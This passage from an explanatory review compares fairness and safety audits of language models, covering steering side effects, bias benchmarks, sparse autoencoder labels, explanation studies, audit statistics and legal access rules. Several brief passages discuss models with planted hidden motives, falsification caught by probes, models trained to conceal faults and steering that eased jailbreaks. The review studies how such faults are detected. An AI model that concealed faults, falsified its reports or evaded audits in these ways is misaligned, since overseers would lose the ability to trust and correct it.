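Prompts had side effects as well. When Durmus and colleagues told the model that it generally supported abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time, compared with 51% when they told it that it generally opposed abortion. The model had probably learned from its training text that these opinions tend to go together, so steering can't be the only cause of the link between them.

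### Newer and larger models

Anthropic's researchers wondered whether features from a larger sparse autoencoder would have fewer side effects. Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond sparse autoencoders, because directions found by simple subtraction, the method behind persona vectors, also have side effects.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement so far in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, and steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards each one that they could reliably change. Another model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. In 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, steering towards one behaviour significantly changed the rating of another, by a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the ratings by only about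 0.007 points.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Steering tended to make a model either more elaborate, with longer explanations and more initiative, or terser. Steering against flattery could therefore also make a model's answers shorter.

The effects were often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose its uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. This limits the usefulness of the geometric argument, because the angle between two directions is the same whichever one the developer steers, so it can't predict both a rise and a fall. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Steering along a direction nearly perpendicular to the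 one for refusal was no less likely to change refusal than steering along any other.

Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by estimating what happens to a direction on its way through the model. From ordinary text, they fitted a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer. If v is the steering direction and r the weights of a probe for another behaviour, the predicted side effect on that behaviour is

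(Wv)·r.

Among the 10% of effects that this method predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58%. A developer could use such forecasts to decide what to test first, but they are wrong about a quarter of the time, which is too often for them to replace the tests. The ratings also need some caution, since human raters reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours.

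In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, up to Llama-3.3-70B, including Gemma-3 27B from the hiring study. They removed the two-dimensional part of the activations most associated with one behaviour and measured the effect on others. The other behaviours often changed as much as the target did, and the effects were again asymmetric. However, the behaviours in the main experiment were five kinds of refusal, such as refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and refusing sexual requests, so it is unsurprising that they affected one another. The study shows that the problem persists in larger models, but it is only weak evidence about whether an edit against racial bias would affect honesty.

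Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of activation steering on the leading commercial models of 2026. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) studied steering by instructions and found that side effects persisted in larger and newer models. For example, models asked to make a text harder to read also made it more formal.

Choosing a different target for an intervention can sometimes reduce its side effects. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) compared two ways to reduce social flattery, such as excessive validation of the user. Steering directly against flattery cut a measure of overall performance by more than half in the worst case. Steering the model's assumptions about the user reduced flattery by a similar amount without that loss, but did little to stop the model from agreeing with factual errors.

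### Scores that hide side effects

An intervention can also seem to reduce bias when it has mainly changed something else. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compared the effects of steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and aggregate scores concealed this. The fine-tuned case is more important because companies almost always deploy fine-tuned models.

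The overall score of StereoSet, a common bias test, shows how this can happen. Each question gives a context, such as "My neighbor is Hispanic", and three possible continuations: a stereotype, a sentence that contradicts the stereotype, and an unrelated sentence about dogs. Let L be the percentage of questions on which the model prefers at least one of the two relevant sentences to the unrelated one. Let S be the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so that 50 is ideal. The overall score is

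L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50.

Suppose a model has L = 90 and S = 65. It scores 90 × 35 / 50 = 63. If steering only makes the unrelated sentences less likely, L might rise to 98 while S stays at 65, which would raise the score to 68.6. The higher score makes the model look fairer, although it prefers stereotypes as often as before.

Reducing bias on one attribute can also increase it on another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) used StereoSet to test four methods of reducing bias on ten models with up to 7 billion parameters. Two of the methods removed a bias direction from the activations. When the researchers targeted one of race, gender, religion and profession, bias on the others often increased, or the model became less coherent. The results for religion are the least certain because they rest on 78 questions, so one changed answer moves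 the score by 1.3 points.

Retraining has similar effects. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer BBQ's gender questions correctly. Accuracy pooled across all questions then improved for most other attributes, so a fairness team that reported only this measure would have called the training a success. But on questions without enough information to answer, where the correct response is "can't tell", accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. Accuracy on these questions also declined for sexual orientation and disability.

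### Specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ask whether steering changes only the property it targets, which they call specificity. They divide this into three requirements:

- **General specificity:** The model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity:** The model keeps closely related behaviour that the developer wants to preserve.
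- **Robust specificity:** The model keeps that related behaviour on inputs unlike those used to develop the steering.

One of their experiments concerns a kind of hallucination in which a model ignores the text in its prompt and answers from memory. For instance, they asked the model who won a 1994 basketball championship and gave it a text naming the wrong team. They wanted steering to make the model follow the text, as a company would want if its documents were more recent than the model's training data. The related behaviour to preserve was answering correctly from memory when the prompt contained no such text. For the unfamiliar inputs, they added a distracting text about the 1996 winner.

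The table gives the share of correct answers before and after steering along a difference between means.

| Model | Text with a new answer | No text | Distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

The last column of results suggests that the steering made the models rely on any text in the prompt, relevant or not. A developer who looked only at the first two columns would think the steering had worked. All five steering methods in the study had this problem, even though the researchers had included questions without any text in the training examples to protect the models' use of memory. They found the same pattern when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused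 most plainly harmful requests but became easier to jailbreak.

The experiments cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and both targets come from safety research. But an edit meant to reduce bias could also pass tests with simple prompts and fail with realistic ones, as the unedited hiring models did.

### A test plan

A developer should run every test on both the original model and the edited one with the same inputs, then repeat the tests with a random direction of the same strength. It also helps to decide beforehand how large a side effect would be unacceptable, because almost any side effect is easy to excuse once the target score has improved.

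With dozens of tests, the Bonferroni correction would prevent most false alarms but could miss real side effects. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the changes it reports. At a rate of 5%, a developer should expect about two of 40 reported changes to be false, which is acceptable if someone then examines all 40.

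The table applies the plan to the two examples that opened this section.

| What to test | After an edit against racial bias in hiring | After an edit against flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Gap in interview rates between matched résumés | Agreement with users who are wrong |
| Related behaviours | Preference for qualified candidates; gaps by gender, age, disability and religion | Agreement with users who are right; willingness to admit uncertainty |
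| The other field's measures | Flattery, false statements and refusal of harmful requests | Matched résumés and loan applications; BBQ, including the share of questions answered |
| Capability | General knowledge, reasoning and fluency | The same, along with the length of answers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | New job advertisements; résumés that suggest race without a name | Long conversations; users who insist; prompts with misleading documents |

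## Judging the evidence and who can check it

Résumé tests like those in the plan above measure what a model does, so a second auditor can repeat them and compare the numbers. Explaining why the model does it requires other evidence. An auditor might report that a feature for race lowered a candidate's score, but the feature might not represent race, or a simple probe might have given the same information with less work. Even a correct explanation might convince an employer without helping them notice discrimination.

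### Labels that don't fit the feature

Sparse autoencoders have too many features for people to label by hand, so a program collects texts in which a feature is active, and a language model describes what the texts have in common. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined such labels for Llama 3.1 8B. They used published autoencoders with about 32,000 features at each of the model's 32 layers.

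Some labels described their features well. The feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". It was also active on "coffin", and when they weakened it, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket". A feature labelled "Morocco" was active on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as relating to discussions of climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

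Features with the same label could also behave differently. Three features at different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and had different effects when used for steering. At another layer, Ronge and colleagues found five features related to coffee and chose ten phrases to suit each label. The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five sets of phrases, compared with one expected by chance.

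These cases were chosen to show that failures are easy to find, so they don't tell us what share of labels are wrong. But a similar error could mislead an audit. Suppose a feature labelled "race" responds to every sense of the word. It would be active on the résumé of someone who runs marathons, and an auditor who trusted the label might report that the model had picked up the applicant's ethnicity. Testing the feature on near misses, such as a page of race results, would expose the mistake before the auditor looked at any résumés.

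### Comparisons with simpler methods

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model represents gender can train an ordinary probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared ordinary probes with probes trained on sparse autoencoder features. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page. They included conditions in which they expected the features to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar kinds of text.

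In their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder probes help a researcher who already has five ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once from the five alone and once from the five plus the sparse autoencoder probes, and compared the two picks on new test data. With plenty of balanced examples, they picked the sparse autoencoder probes in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. An extra option can do harm because a method sometimes does well on validation data by luck. The sparse autoencoder probes gave no consistent gain in the harder conditions either, and on unfamiliar text they often did worse than logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe.

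Newer autoencoders have not changed this result much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports only marginal gains on the same 113 tasks from a newer type that beat earlier ones on another benchmark. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, gives a similar example from steering. On a benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, steering with a difference between mean activations scored 84.5, while steering with the same subtraction on sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods steered at different layers, so the features may not be the only reason for the gap.

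All these comparisons start from a known target, so they suggest that a fairness auditor who already knows which attribute to test can usually do without a sparse autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a list of features may still help in a search without a known target.

For such a search, the features should correspond to concepts the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual scores can show this. They trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them, which limited what the autoencoders could learn. The resulting scores were close to those of fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels predicted the features' activity, 0.69 against 0.72 as a basis for probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model.

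However, the constrained features were not entirely random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A direction of length 1 can meet this condition and still have a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The experiment therefore shows only that good scores on these tests are not enough to prove that trained features are meaningful. It doesn't show that the features are meaningless.

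### Evidence for different claims

An auditor can make several claims about the same feature, and each needs its own evidence. The table adapts criteria from Lamsiyah and colleagues.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right | Selected texts in which the feature is active | Correct predictions for new texts, including near misses |
| The feature predicts an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new kinds of data, compared with a simpler method that had the same information |
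| The model uses the feature | The feature is active when the behaviour occurs | Changes to the feature alter the behaviour, with controls for damage and other pathways |
| The feature can control behaviour | A few successful examples | Better results than simpler methods, with side effects measured |

Even when changing an activation changes a decision, the model may not normally use the information that the researcher changed. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how this can happen, based on work by Makelov and colleagues in 2024. Suppose an activation in a hiring model has two entries. The first is 1 for women and −1 for men, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for everyone, but later layers would add any other value to the hiring score. A researcher takes the direction u = (1, 1)/√2 and moves a man's activation, (−1, 0), to the position that a woman's activation, (1, 0), has along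 u. The two positions differ by √2, so the new activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 · u = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The hiring score rises by 1, which makes gender appear to affect the decision, although gender has no effect in ordinary use because the second entry is always 0. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real effect. If a model has two routes to the same decision, blocking one may change nothing, even though the model normally uses that route.

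In this example, a hiring researcher can catch the false result by changing the name on the résumé and seeing that the score stays the same. A safety researcher who has no such pair of inputs to compare may have only the intervention as causal evidence, with nothing to check it against.

Sparse autoencoders add another source of error because they don't reconstruct activations exactly. Suppose one entry of an activation is 10, the autoencoder reconstructs it as 8, and the researcher removes a feature that contributes 1. Putting the edited reconstruction back into the model gives 7, a drop of 3, of which the feature accounts for only 1. Researchers can avoid this by adding back the 2 that the reconstruction missed, which gives 9.

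### Claims that explanations make AI fairer

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2023), presented at a conference in 2024, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues examined researchers' claims about what explanations do for fairness. Their search in September 2022 found 1,003 records, which they narrowed to 122 articles published since 2016. They then followed citations, which brought the total to 175. They sorted the claims into seven kinds and raised objections to each.

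| Claim about explanations | A main objection |
|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings |
| They let people report whether a model is fair | A model that gives race little weight can still select groups at different rates |
| They reveal where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on an assumed definition of unfairness |
| They help people repair unfairness | Ignoring a sensitive attribute can make a model worse for a minority |
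| They help people judge fairness | Even an accurate explanation can mislead |
| They make people see a system as fairer | People may come to trust an unfair system |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | There is little evidence that people then correct the right decisions |

Deck and colleagues argue that many of the claims are vague, give no moral reason why the stated goal matters, or overstate what the methods can do. They don't reject every use of explanations. The general claim in the first row is the least defensible, because a lender can compare approval rates without explaining any decision, and people can fully understand a model and still think it unfair.

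The objection about reporting matters for audits. Many of the articles used LIME or SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. A lending model might give religion no weight but rely on the applicant's postcode. In a town where religious groups live apart, using postcode could have nearly the same effect as using religion, but LIME and SHAP don't take such correlations into account. A developer can also manipulate explanations to hide a model's reliance on race, as Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) note in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*.

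In some of the studies that Deck and colleagues survey, explanations made people feel better informed, but results on whether people thought the decision was fair were mostly inconclusive. One study found that perceived fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome favoured the person. In another, explanations increased trust even when the scenario suggested that the model was unfair. The survey predates most work on large language models, so its evidence mainly concerns explanations of single decisions, not circuits or steering.

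### Whether explanations help people notice bias

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether extra material in an explanation could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. The researchers divided online participants into three groups, with 28, 27 and 28 people left after an attention check. One group saw a basic explanation, another also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and the third saw everything the researchers had prepared. The researchers measured how far participants agreed with the model, and read their comments to see whether they had noticed discrimination by race or gender.

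The study concludes that such material can lead people to support a discriminatory model without justification. This is plausible, because a model can be accurate on average and still treat one group badly, but the study's groups of participants were small. If the researchers had asked a single yes-or-no question and half the participants had answered "yes", two groups would have had to differ by about 26 percentage points for the result to be significant. The experiment could detect only large effects, so its estimate of their size would be imprecise.

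A second experiment supports a more favourable conclusion. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers concluded that explanations about fairness made the joint decisions fairer. The explanations were also simulated, and they could describe the bias in the advice correctly because the researchers controlled its size and direction. The result suggests that good explanations could help, but doesn't show that existing tools can provide them for a real model.

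An AI's explanations may also contribute little to the better decisions people make with its help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% when they saw its prediction. Adding a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The test did not concern bias, but it shows why an experiment needs a group that sees the AI's advice without an explanation.

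People may not read the explanation at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not look at every explanation in detail, contrary to the researchers' assumption. An auditor has more time and training than an online participant, but AuditBench found a similar problem in its auditing agent, which failed to use relevant evidence.

### Measuring an effect and showing an absence

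A fairness audit with a named attribute can measure an effect and state how uncertain the estimate is. In the earlier invented loan example, mentioning religion flipped 220 of 2,500 decisions to approval and 130 to rejection, a net effect of 3.6 points. With b and c as the two counts and n as the number of applications, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(350 − 3.24) / 2,500 ≈ 0.74%.

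A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 2.1 to 5.1 points. The same calculation can also support a claim that there is almost no effect. If the 350 changed decisions had split evenly, the interval would run from −1.5 to 1.5 points. The lender would then pass if a regulator had decided in advance that an average effect below 2 points was acceptable.

Such a result applies only to the attribute tested and to similar applications. Even a precise measurement with simple prompts would have missed the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic ones. Showing that a model has no bias of any kind would require an open search.

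Safety auditors need to show that a fault is absent more often than bias auditors do, because a developer may want to know that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive. This is harder than confirming a fault, which can take a single clear case, because it requires ruling out situations that nobody has tried. The difference also reflects what researchers in each field expect from their work. Roytburg and Miller describe safety researchers as seeking technical guarantees, often by treating alignment as a formal property to verify, and ethics researchers as concerned with present harms and the institutions that cause them.

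#### When tests find nothing

If a model misbehaves in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent tests find no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. After 10,000 tests that find none, p could still be 0.03%, which is 3,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has ten million.

The 0.03% limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the auditor recognises every case. At its stricter threshold, the falsification probe in the *AgentDecept* study caught 18.9% of the runs that contained falsification. An auditor who relied on such a probe would have to divide the limit by 0.189, raising it to about 0.16%. The limit also does not apply to misbehaviour that appears only with certain users, such as the praise some AuditBench models give Anthropic researchers, if no test includes such a user.

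A full audit has the same weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and the audit would find it 58% of the time, the best rate in AuditBench, without ever raising a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

The best audits for the hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded 15% of the time. At that rate, an audit that finds nothing would lower a 10% probability of a hidden fault only to 8.6%. The 15% rate comes from a planted fault, and nobody knows how often these audits would find a natural one, so a clean result can't be turned into a reliable probability. A paired test of loan applications doesn't have this problem, because its error can be estimated from the same data.

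#### When a feature is inactive

Looking inside the model doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor can't conclude that a concept is absent just because no feature for it is active. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that an autoencoder may split a concept among several features, or a narrow feature may activate in place of a broader one in some contexts. For instance, a feature for women might be inactive in a text about a female nurse because a feature for female nurses already represents that information. Consistent with this warning, sparse autoencoders in an earlier case found no feature for race in a model whose activations differed between Black and White applicants.

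Rare concepts are especially easy to miss. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some of which appeared far more often than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Yet the reconstructions explained 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally seem good.

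Real models may not be built from independent features like these, so the percentages may not carry over. But the reason for the failure applies more widely. An autoencoder is trained to make accurate reconstructions, and a feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens hardly affects the average error. If a model rarely represented an intention to sabotage, an autoencoder might never learn a feature for it, whereas it would be much less likely to miss gender, which appears in so many texts.

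### Who has access to the model

White-box tools need the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) or at least a way to read and change its activations. Companies that sell access to a model usually provide neither. An employer that uses a commercial chatbot to rank applicants can therefore submit matched résumés and compare the answers, but can't look for a race direction in the model's activations or edit it. Karvonen and Marks had the same problem with GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

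This restriction limits safety auditors more than bias auditors. An output test can establish a racial gap in interview rates, which may be all that a court or regulator needs. Deck and colleagues cite researchers who argue that fairness audits don't need explanations at all, at least when the concern is outcomes. An outside auditor still loses the ability to trace the cause of the gap, and explanations built from outputs alone are a poor substitute. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that such methods can't reliably certify that the underlying model is fair. Output tests are less useful to a safety auditor because a model trained to conceal a fault may give few signs of it in its answers.

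Researchers sometimes study an open model instead. Ronge and colleagues had no access to the Claude model behind Anthropic's claims about features, so they tested the claims on Llama. This assumes that different models learn similar features. If that is wrong, the failures and successes they found may not apply to Claude. A developer could also run an outside auditor's probes on its own servers and return only the scores, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to run them properly.

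Developers have full access to their models but also have an interest in the result. In an experiment that Deck and colleagues describe, system providers had an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal unfairness. Ronge and colleagues argue that companies have a greater duty to report failures as well as successes when nobody else can examine their models.

#### System cards

Anthropic has full access to its own models, and its system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's tests, show how it uses that access. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), it measured social bias with BBQ, which needs only the model's answers. For misalignment, it also examined the model's internals, suppressing representations related to being tested to see whether the model would behave worse if it no longer treated a test as a test. Anthropic later used explanations of activations to investigate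 Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language, but it did this in response to odd behaviour, not as a routine test for social bias. These examples come from one developer and don't cover its latest models, but they fit the wider pattern that mechanistic methods appear mostly in safety work.

#### Legal duties

Laws on AI audits mostly rely on outputs and documents. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.75. The calculation doesn't require the model's weights. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers of advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to give outside auditors access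 to the models' internals.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further but treats access as a last resort. Authorities can request the source code of a high-risk system, such as one used for hiring or credit scoring, if documents and ordinary tests have proved insufficient. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. These are powers to investigate, and the Act doesn't make interpretability a routine part of audits. A right to an explanation gives even less access. Deck and colleagues quote the criticism that existing rules don't specify what counts as a valid explanation, which lets a dishonest company satisfy them with a misleading one.
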